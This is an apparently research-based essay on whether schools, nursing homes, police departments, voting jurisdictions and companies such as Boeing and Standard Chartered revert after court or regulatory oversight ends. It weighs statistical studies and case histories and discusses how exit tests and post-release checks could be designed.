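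Other features of the case also help. Anti-discrimination law still applied after the contract ended, and companies hoping to win another had a reason to stay ready. Release did not depend on a test for which a company could stage compliance. Companies filed the workforce reports under a separate requirement, so the data did not deteriorate when oversight stopped, as records of violations can.

Miller's result is the clearest case of persistence among these studies, since the improvement continued to grow after oversight ended. However, the effect was modest and concerns a duty that many employers could fulfil at little continuing cost, so it would be wrong to read it as a forecast for banks.

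### Nursing homes that leave the watch list

Nursing homes are a harder case, because good care costs money every day. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of American nursing home care, runs a Special Focus Facility programme for homes with persistently poor inspection records, which takes fewer than 100 homes at a time. Inspectors visit these homes about every six months, roughly twice as often as other homes, and penalties rise if care does not improve. A home eventually graduates, closes or loses its public funding.

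To graduate, a home has to do well enough on two regular inspections in a row, with no serious problem in between. For years this meant having no deficiency that harmed residents or created a widespread risk of harm. The home then went back to ordinary inspections.

Jordan Rau (2017), in *Poor Patient Care at Many Nursing Homes Despite Stricter Oversight*, looked at 528 homes that had graduated from the programme before 2014 and were still open. In the previous three years, 52 per cent of them had harmed patients or put them in serious jeopardy. That is a poor record for homes that had passed a test of safety, although the figure, like Claypool's, needs a comparison with similar homes that never entered the programme.

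Part of the trouble may be that the test lets some homes graduate by luck, without improving. A home with an even chance of passing any one inspection will take six inspections, on average, to pass two in a row, so at two inspections a year it will graduate after about three years. Other homes may have improved for the inspections and cut staff later, which would fit the peak before exit. A count of relapses cannot distinguish these two kinds of home. Homes may also decline slowly after graduating, particularly where managers and nurses leave often.

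In October 2022 CMS tightened the programme, so that to graduate a home now needs two consecutive inspections with no more than 12 deficiencies each, none of them at the more serious levels. CMS also began to monitor graduates closely for three years, and it can impose heavier penalties on a home that gets worse again, up to ending its public funding. This is close to a re-entry trigger, and it covers the period when a staged improvement should start to fade.

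Comparing homes that graduated just before the change with those that graduated just after would give some idea of whether the extra monitoring works. But CMS made graduation harder at the same time, so the later graduates may simply have been better homes. Researchers would also need to follow the homes beyond the third year, when the extra monitoring ends too.

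## Statistical studies of public bodies after oversight

Courts released more than 200 American school districts from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2010, often for reasons that had little to do with the schools. Public schools report their pupils' race to the federal government whether or not a court supervises them. Schools are therefore the best public bodies in which to study reversion. Segregation returned after release, though usually slowly and only in part. There is much less evidence on police forces, except on hiring, and researchers disagree about what happened to voting after oversight ended.

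### Schools released from court orders

*The End of Court-Ordered Desegregation* (Lutz, 2011) found that ending a desegregation order led to a moderate rise in segregation. It used an event study, which lines districts up by their year of release and estimates the change in each year before and after it. An earlier version, *Post Brown vs. the Board of Education* (Lutz, 2005), describes the sample as a national set of districts that were under an order in 1991. Districts still under an order served as the comparison for those that had been released. The estimates for the years before release should show whether released districts were already becoming more segregated.

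The rise in segregation took years. *School Segregation, Educational Attainment, and Crime* (Billings, Deming and Rockoff, 2014) reports Lutz's results on an exposure index, which measures how far pupils of different races share the same schools. The index hardly changed at first, and moved by about 3.5 percentage points over ten years. The paper also credits Lutz with finding that about 60 per cent of an order's original effect on integration disappeared within ten years.

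Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If 3.5 points is 60 per cent of the original effect, that effect was only about 6 points, but the same article reports an effect of roughly 13 points or slightly more for the orders of the 1960s and 1970s. By that measure, districts lost about a quarter of the gain. In the 2005 version, Lutz called the rise in segregation "significantly smaller" than the fall the plans had achieved, which fits a quarter better than 60 per cent. The figures may differ partly because the plans had already lost some of their effect before release, as white families moved away, so there was less to reverse.

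The comparison depends on the timing of release being partly accidental, and Lutz gives good examples of this. In Cleveland, the judge who had overseen the case since 1973 died, and his successor quickly ended it. Federal judges in one part of Alabama decided to deal with all their old desegregation cases, and seven districts won release in 2002 alone. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the county government asked for release over the school board's objection. But elsewhere school boards asked for release, and a board that wants to return to neighbourhood schools is presumably more likely to ask.

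By 2005 every contested request for release since 1990 had succeeded. Under the Supreme Court's test, a district must be unlikely to return to its former ways. Since none of these districts failed, the test cannot have separated those that would stay integrated from those that would not. Perhaps only districts with strong cases applied, but the later rise in segregation suggests that passing was a weak predictor of how integrated the schools would be ten years later.

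Legally, that rise was not a relapse, because after release a district could let its schools resegregate completely as long as it did not set out to separate pupils by race. Other court rulings made it harder for districts to run race-based plans voluntarily, so some could not have kept their old assignment system even if they had wanted to. Schools are therefore a limited guide to banks or police forces, which are free to keep almost any reform after the overseer leaves.

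*Brown Fades* (Reardon, Grewal, Kalogrides and colleagues, 2012) found a similar result in more than 200 medium-sized and large districts released between 1991 and 2009. Segregation rose gradually compared with districts still under an order. It rose more in the South, in elementary schools, and in districts where it had been low before release. The last finding suggests that good performance under supervision may not predict good performance without it, though the pattern is partly arithmetic, since a district whose order had done little to reduce segregation had little progress to reverse.

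### Charlotte, where the rules changed in one summer

An average across many districts can make reversion look gentler than it is in a single district. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, the desegregation order had required each school's share of Black pupils to stay within 15 percentage points of the district average. The district did this by busing children from inner-city neighbourhoods to schools in the white suburbs. In 1997 a parent sued because a magnet school, one with a special programme that draws pupils from across the district, had rejected their child because of race. The courts eventually closed the whole desegregation case, and the district had to end race-based busing by April 2002.

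For the autumn of 2002, the district drew a new boundary around each school, based mostly on enrolment forecasts. The default was a nearby school, though families could apply to others. About half of all pupils received a new assignment. The share of middle and high school pupils in schools that were more than 65 per cent Black rose from 12 to 21 per cent in a year. The exposure index moved by about 5 points in that year and about 13 points in seven years, nearly as much as court-ordered desegregation had achieved in the 1960s and 1970s.

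Billings and colleagues used the new boundaries to study how the change affected children. A line drawn through a neighbourhood could send pupils on one side of a street to a school with many more Black and Hispanic classmates than pupils on the other side had. Families could hardly have predicted where the lines would fall, and neighbours on either side had similar family incomes and earlier test scores. The researchers followed 43,949 pupils and grouped them by their addresses from years before the change, so later moves could not distort the groups.

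The table gives the estimated effect of a new school zone with 10 percentage points more minority pupils, meaning Black and Hispanic pupils.

| Outcome | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|
| High school exam scores | All pupils | Down 0.014 standard deviations |
| Finishing high school | Non-minority pupils | Down 1.0 percentage point |
| Starting a four-year college | Non-minority pupils | Down 1.1 points |
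| Finishing high school or starting college | Minority pupils | No clear change |
| Ever arrested | Minority boys | Up 1.6 points |
| Ever jailed | Minority boys | Up 1.3 points |

The effect on exam scores looks tiny partly because many children did not attend the school they were zoned for. When the minority share in a child's zone was 10 percentage points higher, the share in the school the child attended was only about 2.5 points higher. Dividing the exam effect by one quarter gives about 0.055 standard deviations for each 10-point difference in the school attended, which is in line with earlier research. Across the district, the racial gap in exam scores widened by a small amount, about 0.025 standard deviations. The racial gap in arrests among boys widened by nearly 2 percentage points, a serious increase that lasted until the data ended in 2011.

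Charlotte also tried to compensate by giving high-poverty schools smaller classes, teacher bonuses and money for renovation. Pupils who were still in middle school when busing ended, and so had longer to benefit, did better academically than those already in high school. A 10-point higher share of minority pupils in a school zone reduced college attendance by 0.6 points for the older group but raised it by 0.5 points for the younger group. The researchers call the link between this difference and the extra money suggestive. The effect on arrests did not shrink for the younger group, so money may be able to replace only some of what an order provided.

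This design measures differences between neighbours, so it misses effects that everyone shared, such as shorter bus rides. It also can't separate the effects of race from those of poverty, because schools with more minority pupils also had more poor pupils. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime if some schools call the police more readily than others. Still, few studies of release get this close to a controlled experiment.

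### What happened to pupils elsewhere

National findings are less consistent. Lutz found that release raised the dropout rate of Black pupils outside the South but didn't change it in the South, where the estimates in the earlier version were precise enough to rule out a large change. David Liebowitz, whose work is covered in Chalkbeat's *When school districts resegregate, more black and Hispanic students drop out*, compared released districts with similar ones still under an order. He found immediate and lasting increases in dropout rates of 3 percentage points for Hispanic pupils and 1 point for Black pupils, with no increase for white pupils.

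If segregation rose only gradually, it does not easily explain an immediate rise in dropout. Release from court oversight may have changed other things first. Lutz points out that courts had monitored how minority pupils were doing, and that districts might spend less effort on them when the monitoring stopped. If so, part of the harm came from the end of monitoring, and a study that measured only the racial mix of schools would miss it.

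Studies of health have found both harm and benefit. Shen (2018), in *The association between the end of court-ordered school desegregation and preterm births*, used more than 183,000 birth records from 1992 to 2002 and linked release to a rise of 0.8 percentage points in preterm births among Black mothers. *Individual and regional differences in the effects of school racial segregation* suggests that resegregation may have done more harm to Black pupils' health in the South, where districts resegregated faster. Lutz found the opposite regional pattern for dropout. But *The end of court-ordered desegregation and US children's health* found that release raised segregation and was associated with better mental health among Black children. Minority pupils in a mostly white school may face hostility that they escape in a neighbourhood school. This finding is a good reason to ask separately whether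 an organisation reverts and whether the people the order protected are worse off.

### How much of the national rise came from release

Spector (2024) reports in *70 years after Brown v. Board of Education, new research shows rise* that by 2024 courts had released roughly two-thirds of the school districts that were under a desegregation order in 1991. The article describes research by Sean Reardon and Ann Owens, who found that segregation between white and Black pupils in the 100 largest districts had risen 64 per cent since 1988. Neighbourhoods became less segregated over roughly the same period, which should have made schools less segregated too. Reardon and Owens attribute the whole rise between 2000 and 2019 to release from court orders together with the growth of school choice, which they measured by the spread of charter schools (publicly funded but independently run).

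Accounts of this research disagree about how much each cause contributed. Chalkbeat's *Study finds segregation increasing in large districts* (2024) reports that segregation would be about 20 per cent lower if the orders had stayed in place and 14 per cent lower without charter growth. Chin's *School Segregation Research Factsheet* reports that segregation would have grown 12 per cent less between 1991 and 2019 without releases from the orders, and 40 per cent less without charter schools.

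These two accounts are very far apart, though they sound alike. If segregation in 1991 is set at 100, the 25 per cent rise that Chalkbeat gives takes it to 125 by 2019. A level 20 per cent lower would be 100, so release would explain the entire increase. On Chin's figure, release explains 12 per cent of the increase, or 3 of the 25 points. The accounts also differ on which cause mattered more. Until someone reconciles them, the studies that follow individual districts before and after release are a safer guide to its effects.

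The size of the national rise is also debatable. The 25 per cent increase across districts with at least 2,500 Black pupils is 3.5 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. In Youth Today's *Schools are more segregated than 30 years ago* (2024), the education researcher Brian Kisida doubts that the trend since 1990 should be called "resegregation", and Owens agrees that schools are far more mixed than before 1954. Kisida and two colleagues had earlier estimated that charter schools accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of school segregation. Most of what the orders achieved nationally seems to have lasted after they ended, although Charlotte's case alone would suggest otherwise.

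### Police forces under decrees

No comparable body of work exists for police. Three studies come up often in arguments about whether decrees work, but two of them do not examine what happens after a decree ends.

In *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation*, Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017) counted federal lawsuits accusing officers of violating people's constitutional rights in 23 places where the Justice Department had intervened, including Los Angeles, Detroit and New Orleans. According to Improving Police's *Federal consent decrees* (2017), the risk of such a suit fell by as much as 36 per cent, usually while a consent decree was in effect. A summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance adds that this reduction may not last.

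That is consistent with a step back, but lawsuits are a slow and noisy measure of conduct. People often have two or three years to sue, so some suits filed soon after release concern what officers did under supervision. The attention a federal investigation brings to a department may also encourage residents to sue over conduct they would previously have let go. Suits would then peak around the time the decree began and fall afterwards, even if policing did not change. The researchers described the reduction as modest and offered several possible reasons for it.

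*Going Local* (Goh, 2020) found that police departments under a decree with a court-appointed monitor had about 29 per cent fewer killings by police, while investigations alone made no clear difference. This suggests that the monitor matters, but it does not show whether the effect lasts after the monitor leaves.

*Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) examines the period after an investigation opens, rather than after oversight ends. In most cities, homicide and total crime fell. In five cities where the investigation followed a widely publicised death or shooting, including Baltimore and Chicago, both rose sharply. The paper estimates almost 900 extra homicides over two years. Its leading explanation is that police activity dropped abruptly. In Chicago, recorded encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90 per cent in the month after the investigation was announced.

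| Study | What it counts | Period it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, Meitl and Worrall | Civil rights lawsuits | Mostly supervision, with some evidence after it | Up to 36% lower risk, which may not last |
| Goh | Killings by police | Supervision | About 29% fewer with a court-appointed monitor |
| Devi and Fryer | Crime | After an investigation opens | Lower in most cities, much higher in five |

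Devi and Fryer's result still matters for studying what happens when oversight ends. When police have fewer encounters with the public, they have fewer occasions to use force, as in Seattle. When normal activity returns, force rises again. If this happens near the end of the decree, it will look like a relapse in a simple before-and-after comparison. A study of what happens after decrees end would need to count encounters as well as incidents. Nobody has yet published one that follows a large group of departments for years after their decrees ended and compares them with departments that stayed under supervision.

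### Officers hired under court orders

Police hiring is the exception, and the results are much more encouraging. From the 1970s on, many American police forces had to hire more Black officers, and sometimes more women, after losing or settling discrimination lawsuits. Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, used differences in the timing and outcome of these suits to estimate what the hiring plans achieved. (Amalia Miller is not the Miller who studied federal contractors.)

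The plans raised the Black share of employees by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, in senior ranks as well as junior ones. Those gains did not erode in the fifteen years after the plans ended, but departments released from a plan added Black officers significantly more slowly than departments whose plans continued. Women gained only slightly, and only in the lower ranks.

One reason for the difference from schools is mechanical. A police officer hired under an order is still there when the order ends. A pupil's assignment to a school lasts only until the district changes the map. Suppose an order has produced a gain G, a fraction q of the positions turns over each year, and the organisation goes straight back to its old practice on release. After t years the remaining gain is:

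G × (1 − q)^t

If the gain is 6 points and 5 per cent of officers leave each year, about 2.8 points would remain after fifteen years. If a district reassigns every pupil at once, none of the gain remains after a year. Charlotte was between these two cases, since it reassigned half its pupils in a single summer. Districts that redrew a few boundaries at a time, or changed them only when they opened a new school, would lose their gains over many years, as the national averages show.

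As with the federal contractors, slow turnover can't fully explain why the gain lasted. On these assumptions, more than half of it should have disappeared after fifteen years, but Miller and Segal found no erosion. The departments probably kept hiring Black officers at a higher rate than before the lawsuits. Some may have replaced entrance exams that screened out good Black applicants, and Black officers may have brought in recruits whom the old department would never have reached. A less flattering possibility is that the people hired under a plan had not yet reached retirement. Many officers stay until they qualify for a pension after 20 or 25 years, so departures come in waves.

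When overseers decide what a decree should require, they can consider that a change the organisation would have to work to undo tends to outlast one it has to renew every year. This is also a reason for caution about using staff counts to judge other reforms. The hiring orders were meant to bring Black officers into departments, so their continued presence was a success in itself, but it would not show that a department uses less force or investigates complaints properly.

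### Advance approval of voting changes

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 went further than any police decree. In places with a history of excluding Black voters, mostly in the South, officials needed approval from the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington before they could change any election rule, whether they were redrawing a district map or moving a polling station. Under this requirement, known as preclearance, officials had to prove that the change would not discriminate.

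From 1984 a state or county could leave through a procedure known as bailout, which had one of the most carefully written exit conditions in American law. The place had to show a federal court that for ten years it had, among other things:

- used no discriminatory test for voting
- submitted every change for approval before making it
- received no objection to any of them
- lost or settled no voting discrimination case
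- removed election methods that weakened minority votes and made real efforts to widen access

The local governments inside a jurisdiction's borders also had to meet the conditions for bailout. The court kept the case for another ten years after release, and had to reopen it if the Justice Department or an affected voter alleged conduct that would have prevented bailout. Unlike the FTC's re-entry trigger, this one works after supervision ends. The people the law protects can also set it off, so it does not depend on who controls the government.

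In 2013 Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that nearly 200 jurisdictions had bailed out. Many of them were small, and for a long time few jurisdictions used the route. A good record after bailout would be weak evidence about other jurisdictions, since only places with a clean decade could apply. But the design addresses two problems that Oakland's release left open. Ten years is long enough to make staged compliance hard to sustain, and the second ten years mean that a place that did stage it gains little by stopping.

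The Supreme Court then ended supervision almost everywhere at once. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), five justices struck down the formula for deciding which places needed approval, because it relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. The nine whole states and parts of six others that were still covered did not have to pass a test to leave supervision, and the ten-year reopening rule did not apply to them because it was part of bailout.

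On the day preclearance ended, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had refused to approve the year before. Within two months, North Carolina passed a law that required identification, shortened early voting and ended same-day registration. The cuts to early voting were in force for the 2014 election. In 2016, a federal appeals court struck down the law's main provisions, finding that legislators had intended to discriminate against Black voters. Under preclearance, the state would have had to justify the changes before using them in an election.

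### Turnout since 2013

Election rules reverted, but studies disagree about whether voting did. In *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?*, Ang (2019) compared places that Congress brought under preclearance in 1975 with places it did not. He found that oversight raised turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run, mainly because more minority citizens voted. This figure measures the effect of gaining oversight, although people often cite it as the likely drop in turnout from the 2013 decision. Losing oversight need not have the opposite effect, because citizens who have voted for decades may carry on when voting becomes harder, much as officers hired under an order stay in their jobs.

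Komisarchik and White, in *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, compared formerly covered places with others before and after the decision and found no clear fall in Black or Hispanic turnout. The Brennan Center (2024), in *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022*, used nearly a billion voting records and found that the gap between white and non-white turnout had grown about twice as fast in formerly covered places as in similar places elsewhere. The Brennan Center campaigns for stronger voting protections, but its conclusion should still be judged on the evidence.

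Both findings could be right. Suppose Black turnout in a county rises from 60 to 62 per cent while white turnout rises from 65 to 71. The gap grows from 5 points to 9 even though Black turnout has not fallen. The Brennan Center's data also run to 2022, and effects that build up as officials close polling places and redraw districts would be easier to see after several elections. But 2008 and 2012 are a difficult starting point, because Barack Obama's campaigns raised Black turnout to unusual levels. Comparing covered and uncovered places removes that problem only if the campaigns had a similar effect in both.

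Turnout can also hold up because campaigns and civil rights groups respond to restrictive rule changes by spending money to help voters obtain identification and find their new polling places. The total may then stay the same even though voting has become harder. That would count as persistence in a turnout study, but it would depend on volunteers repeating the work at every election. Counting the rule changes themselves would show more directly what the supervised governments did after oversight ended.

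The Voting Rights Act still allowed courts to put a state or county back under preclearance if they found deliberate discrimination. In 2016, judges made that finding against North Carolina but declined to use the power because they considered blocking the state's law enough.

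## Case histories of release

Statistics from hundreds of districts or companies can show how much reversion follows release, but they rarely show how it happens. Single cases can show this if someone kept records.

### Pittsburgh: sound after one year, worse after ten

In April 1997 Pittsburgh became the first city to sign a federal consent decree over police misconduct. The police had to record every use of force, traffic stop and search, to build a computer system to flag officers with unusual records, and to retrain officers every year. The city also had to investigate complaints properly. A monitor reported to the judge each quarter and allowed a failure rate of no more than 5 per cent. In September 2002, a few months after the decree's five-year minimum, the court released the police with the Justice Department's agreement. It kept the city's complaints office under the decree because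 the office had a long backlog and its investigations were poor.

Davis, Henderson and Ortiz studied the department for a year from March 2003 for *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?* (2005). They sat in on management meetings, surveyed more than 100 officers and repeated an earlier telephone survey of 400 residents. The warning system was still running, and managers were adding new kinds of data to it. Commanders still met every quarter to discuss flagged officers by name. An internal unit had taken over the monitor's inspections. The researchers concluded that the reforms "remained in full force".

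Most of this evidence is about whether the systems were running. The inspectors looked for posters, complaint brochures and signed forms, and told stations which week to expect them. They caught some real lapses, such as supervisors who checked too rarely on officers under watch. Officers sent for retraining through the warning system mostly learned to fill in paperwork correctly. Davis and colleagues were reassured by a fall in the use of force during 2003, but a budget crisis was shrinking the department from 1,175 officers to 915, and fewer officers usually have fewer violent encounters. The Justice Department, which had brought the case, also paid for the study.

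Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, revisited Pittsburgh using a decade of figures and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Allegations against officers averaged 556 a year under the decree and 822 in the six years after it, a rise of 48 per cent. Recorded uses of force averaged 1,033 a year from 2003 to 2005 and 1,427 from 2006 to 2012. Over the same decade, the department disciplined fewer officers. Crime also fell, so rising violence in the city doesn't explain the increase in force.

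The figures on allegations are weaker evidence of a change at release than they appear. They come from a citizen review board that voters created in 1997, and residents may have taken years to learn about it. Allegations were also already rising under the decree. The midpoints of the two periods are 5.5 years apart, so a steady increase of about 48 allegations a year would produce the whole difference between the averages even if nothing changed at release. Chanin reports that allegations rose more sharply after the decree ended, but comparing the two averages can't confirm that.

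The timing of the force figures makes them more useful. Robert McNeilly, the police chief since 1996 and a strong supporter of the decree, left in January 2006 when a new mayor took office. He had offered to stay for a while to explain how the city had complied, but the mayor's spokesman replied that this was "a matter of public record". Davis and colleagues' quarterly figures add up to 1,092 uses of force in 2003, so the next two years must have averaged about 1,000. Force was flat or falling for three years after the monitor stopped watching the police, and was higher after McNeilly left.

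This suggests that the chief was holding the reforms together. But the court released the complaints office, the last part under supervision, only in 2005. The chief left within about a year of that, so nobody can fully separate the effects of the two changes.

The 1,900 uses of force that Kelly and colleagues give for 2005 can't come from the same count as Chanin's average, because that would leave only about 100 for all of 2004. One source may count incidents while the other counts each officer or type of force separately. Both show a rise of around 40 per cent, which is some reassurance that the use of force did increase.

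Later events fit Chanin's account. In 2009 protesters at an international summit accused the police of mass false arrests. When the review board tried to investigate, the city went to court to keep documents from it, and the mayor then replaced five of the board's seven members. In 2010 officers badly injured Jordan Miles, an unarmed 18-year-old. A jury later found that they had arrested him unlawfully, though it cleared them of excessive force. The second chief after McNeilly went to prison for diverting city funds. By 2014 another new mayor was saying the department was "on the verge of another consent decree".

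### Cincinnati and Washington

Chanin had hoped to include more departments. Eleven had reached compliance by the time of the study, but only Pittsburgh, Cincinnati and Washington were willing or able to share their data.

Cincinnati did best. Its federal agreement ran from 2002 to 2007, alongside a private settlement with community groups and the police union that also changed how officers dealt with crime and disorder. Uses of force fell by 46 per cent between 2002 and 2012 while crime rates stayed fairly stable. A complaints authority created by the reforms investigated 56 allegations of excessive force in 2012, 36 per cent fewer than in 2006, the last full year of supervision. The fall in allegations is more convincing because complaining had become easier. Residents once had to go to a police station, but now they could phone or email.

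Washington's record is mixed. Allegations of misconduct rose from 771 in 2007 to 1,063 in 2008, when the monitor left, and 1,259 in 2009. Recorded use of force fell sharply in those two years, and lawsuits over force did not increase. Chanin treats June 2008 as the end of the agreement, whereas Kelly and colleagues use 2012, so "after release" refers to different years in the two accounts.

Chanin draws no causal conclusions from the three cities but blames the way supervision usually ends. The Justice Department declares a police department reformed and leaves, which signals to officers that reform is finished. Chanin would prefer periodic outside checks after release, by federal lawyers or a state agency like one New Jersey set up.

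### Los Angeles: release in two steps

In 1999, an officer in a Los Angeles police anti-gang unit claimed that he and dozens of colleagues routinely framed suspects. Courts overturned about 100 convictions. The decree that followed in June 2001 required tighter control of gang units, closer review of force, records of stops, and a computer system for spotting risky officers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. v. City of Los Angeles*. The decree was meant to last five years, but in 2006 Judge Gary Feess found major tasks unfinished and added three more. The monitor and civil rights groups had asked for only two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD Faces 3 More Years of Scrutiny*.

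Shortly before the extended decree ran out, a Harvard evaluation, *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* (Stone, Foglesong and Cole, 2009), found that 83 per cent of residents thought the police were doing a good or excellent job, and that serious force had fallen every year since 2004. NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving* gives the rate as 8.1 incidents per 10,000 arrests in 2004 and 6.2 in 2008. This rate also falls when officers make more arrests, and arrests were rising. A 31 per cent increase in arrests between those years would have produced the same drop even if the number of serious incidents had not changed.

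Black residents made up 22 per cent of the people stopped but 42 per cent of those who reported an injury from a baton, kick, stun gun or takedown. The police chief, William Bratton, had asked for the study, and a private foundation that supports the department paid for it, according to Police Magazine's *Report Shows Gains by LAPD* (2009). The department hoped to use it to persuade Feess to end the decree. None of this makes the findings wrong, but an overseer should know who commissioned the evidence used to argue for release. Stone and colleagues said they could not tell whether the improvements would last.

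Feess ended the decree that July and replaced it with a smaller agreement, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order re Transition Agreement* (2009). The inspector general of the city's Police Commission, a permanent civilian body, took over the checking in three areas:

- whether supervisors really used the warning system to look for patterns in an officer's record
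- how well the department investigated complaints of biased policing
- whether officers in certain units filed the financial disclosures meant to expose corruption

Feess added the gang units himself. The Justice Department could see everything the inspector general had seen, had 45 days to object to each review, and could take an unresolved objection back to court. The former monitor agreed to advise for free, with full access to the department. Most of the reviews were due to finish after about 18 months, and the financial reviews after three years. Feess dismissed the case in May 2013.

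This is one of the better exits on record. For almost four years, the federal government could watch the local overseer work while a judge could still step in. But the design had gaps. Only the Justice Department could enforce the agreement against the city, so the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had opposed ending the decree, could do little more than comment. The financial reviews also covered only procedure, such as whether officers handed in their forms on time and whether the department checked that the forms were complete, not what the forms revealed about officers' finances.

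### What happened to the stop data

While the decree was in force, the Los Angeles police had to publish statistics by race and area twice a year. One of these reports, LAPD's *Arrest, Discipline, Use of Force, Field Data Capture, and Audit Statistics* (2021), covers the second half of 2004. Sunlight Foundation's *Consent decrees open police data, but for a limited time only* reports that the stop data were no longer public after the decree ended, and cites Los Angeles as a warning to other cities.

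The last report Sunlight found was from 2006, three years before the decree ended, so release can't fully explain why it found no later ones. City of Los Angeles' *Vehicle and Pedestrian Stop Data 2010 to June 30th, 2018* lists stops for most of the following decade, and USC Neighborhood Data for Social Change, a university data project, says the police have published such data since 2011. But the ACLU of Southern California says the department stopped collecting detailed information about what happened during stops as soon as federal oversight ended in 2009. Outsiders could still count stops but had much less information for judging them.

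In July 2018, after a gap of about nine years, a California law took over the decree's role in requiring fuller records of stops. *Review of Stops Conducted by the Los Angeles Police Department in 2019*, by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, used those records and a sample of videos to examine 712,408 stops from 2019.

Even with better records, a department's own summary can mislead. In 2021 the LAPD admitted that it had given a newspaper too low a count of traffic stops in South Los Angeles, where an elite unit had reportedly resumed a disputed strategy. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD admits it made hundreds more traffic stops in South L.A* (2021) explains that staff had counted the cards officers fill in after interviews, but many stops produce no card.

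There is less evidence on the LAPD's conduct after its consent decree ended in 2013 than there is for Pittsburgh. When the decree was lifted, the local head of the ACLU said it had largely achieved its purpose, but warned about backsliding and racial disparities (Los Angeles Times, *Federal judge lifts LAPD consent decree*, 2013). In *Understanding Police Reform*, a history of the department up to recent years, Barno (2023) argues that its practices improved in ways most reformers would welcome, but its basic idea of whom to police and how did not change. If Barno is right, data on the use of force could show that improvements lasted, while data on who gets stopped could show that there had been little change to sustain.

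### Boeing: an agreement with nobody inside

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about software involved in both crashes. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA and suspended the charge for three years. Boeing had to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and improve its programme for preventing fraud. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they judged that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not taken part. Boeing would instead report on its own progress.

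On 5 January 2024, two days before the term ran out, a panel filling an unused door opening blew off a nearly new 737 Max in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel the previous September to reach damaged rivets and put it back without four bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal.

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing disagreed, but that July it agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, objecting to the role of diversity in choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have. By May 2025 the department had new leaders, and it settled for a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, with a compliance consultant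 instead of a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He wrote that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but had no power to refuse it.

The bolts went missing while Boeing was still under supervision, so this is not a case of a company relapsing after supervision ended, though people often tell it that way. The agreement was also about lying to a regulator, not about how workers assembled aircraft, and a monitor who specialised in fraud might never have visited the factory floor. The stronger criticism is about the information prosecutors had. They announced no breach during three years of Boeing's own reports, then announced one four months after an accident. If the panel had held for another week, the agreement would quite possibly have ended on schedule.

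The FAA, unlike the prosecutors, had inspectors and a permanent role. After the accident it limited production of the 737 Max to 38 aircraft a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. Like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth, the limit cost the company more the longer its problems lasted. But the FAA was also overseeing Boeing in September 2023, so having a permanent overseer does not guarantee that lapses will be prevented.

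### Standard Chartered: a two-year term that lasted eight

Standard Chartered, a British bank, signed a two-year deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012 after moving money through New York for customers in Iran and other countries under US sanctions. New York State's banking regulator had separately placed a monitor in the bank. In August 2014 the bank paid that regulator another $300 million because the monitor found that the bank's software was not flagging many risky transactions.

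Four months later, with the original term about to expire, federal prosecutors extended the agreement by three years and required a monitor of their own. From late 2017, they extended the agreement several more times while they investigated further dealings with Iran. That investigation closed in April 2019, when the bank admitted more sanctions violations and agreed to pay American and British authorities over $1 billion. Prosecutors let the monitorship end but extended the agreement a final time, until April 2021.

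The criminal conspiracy that prosecutors charged in 2019 ran from 2007 to 2011, before the 2012 agreement, though some of the violations that the US Treasury penalised at the same time continued until 2014. Most of the misconduct uncovered in the extra years was therefore old, so the length of the supervision is poor evidence that the bank was still breaking sanctions towards the end of it. The case does show that a sunset date can be useful when the overseer has fresh information and can postpone it. Prosecutors could also have extended Boeing's agreement, but they had no monitor to give them reasons for doing so.

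Much less is known about how the bank has behaved since 2021, because the public has never seen the monitors' full reports.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | Leadership | Who else was checking | What the public could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh police | A new mayor replaced the reforming chief | Internal inspectors and a weak review board | Little; the city refused requests for data | Systems intact after a year, more force later |
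| Los Angeles police | The next chief had helped carry out the decree | The Police Commission's inspector general | Stop counts, with less detail until 2018 | Oversight bodies lasted; conduct is harder to judge |
| Boeing | One chief executive for the whole term | The aviation regulator | Accident findings, but few compliance records | A breach, then a new agreement without a monitor |
| Standard Chartered | A new chief executive in 2015 | State, federal and British bank regulators | Penalties, but not full monitors' reports | Repeated extensions, then release |

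Leadership has the clearest link to what happened in the police cases, though what the new leaders wanted seems to matter more than how many there were. Bratton left Los Angeles in 2009, around the time the decree ended, and the reforms survived because his successor, Charlie Beck, had worked on them. In Pittsburgh, the new mayor wanted a break with the old chief. An overseer can't choose the next chief, but it could delay full release until the leadership has changed once. The drawback is that a department with as much turnover as Oakland's, which has had 16 chiefs, might never be released.

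A permanent local overseer helped in Los Angeles and Cincinnati. Pittsburgh had one too, but a judge ruled in 2002 that its review board could not compel officers to testify, and the mayor could replace members who became inconvenient. An exit test might therefore cover whether a local overseer exists, who appoints it, and whether it can demand documents.

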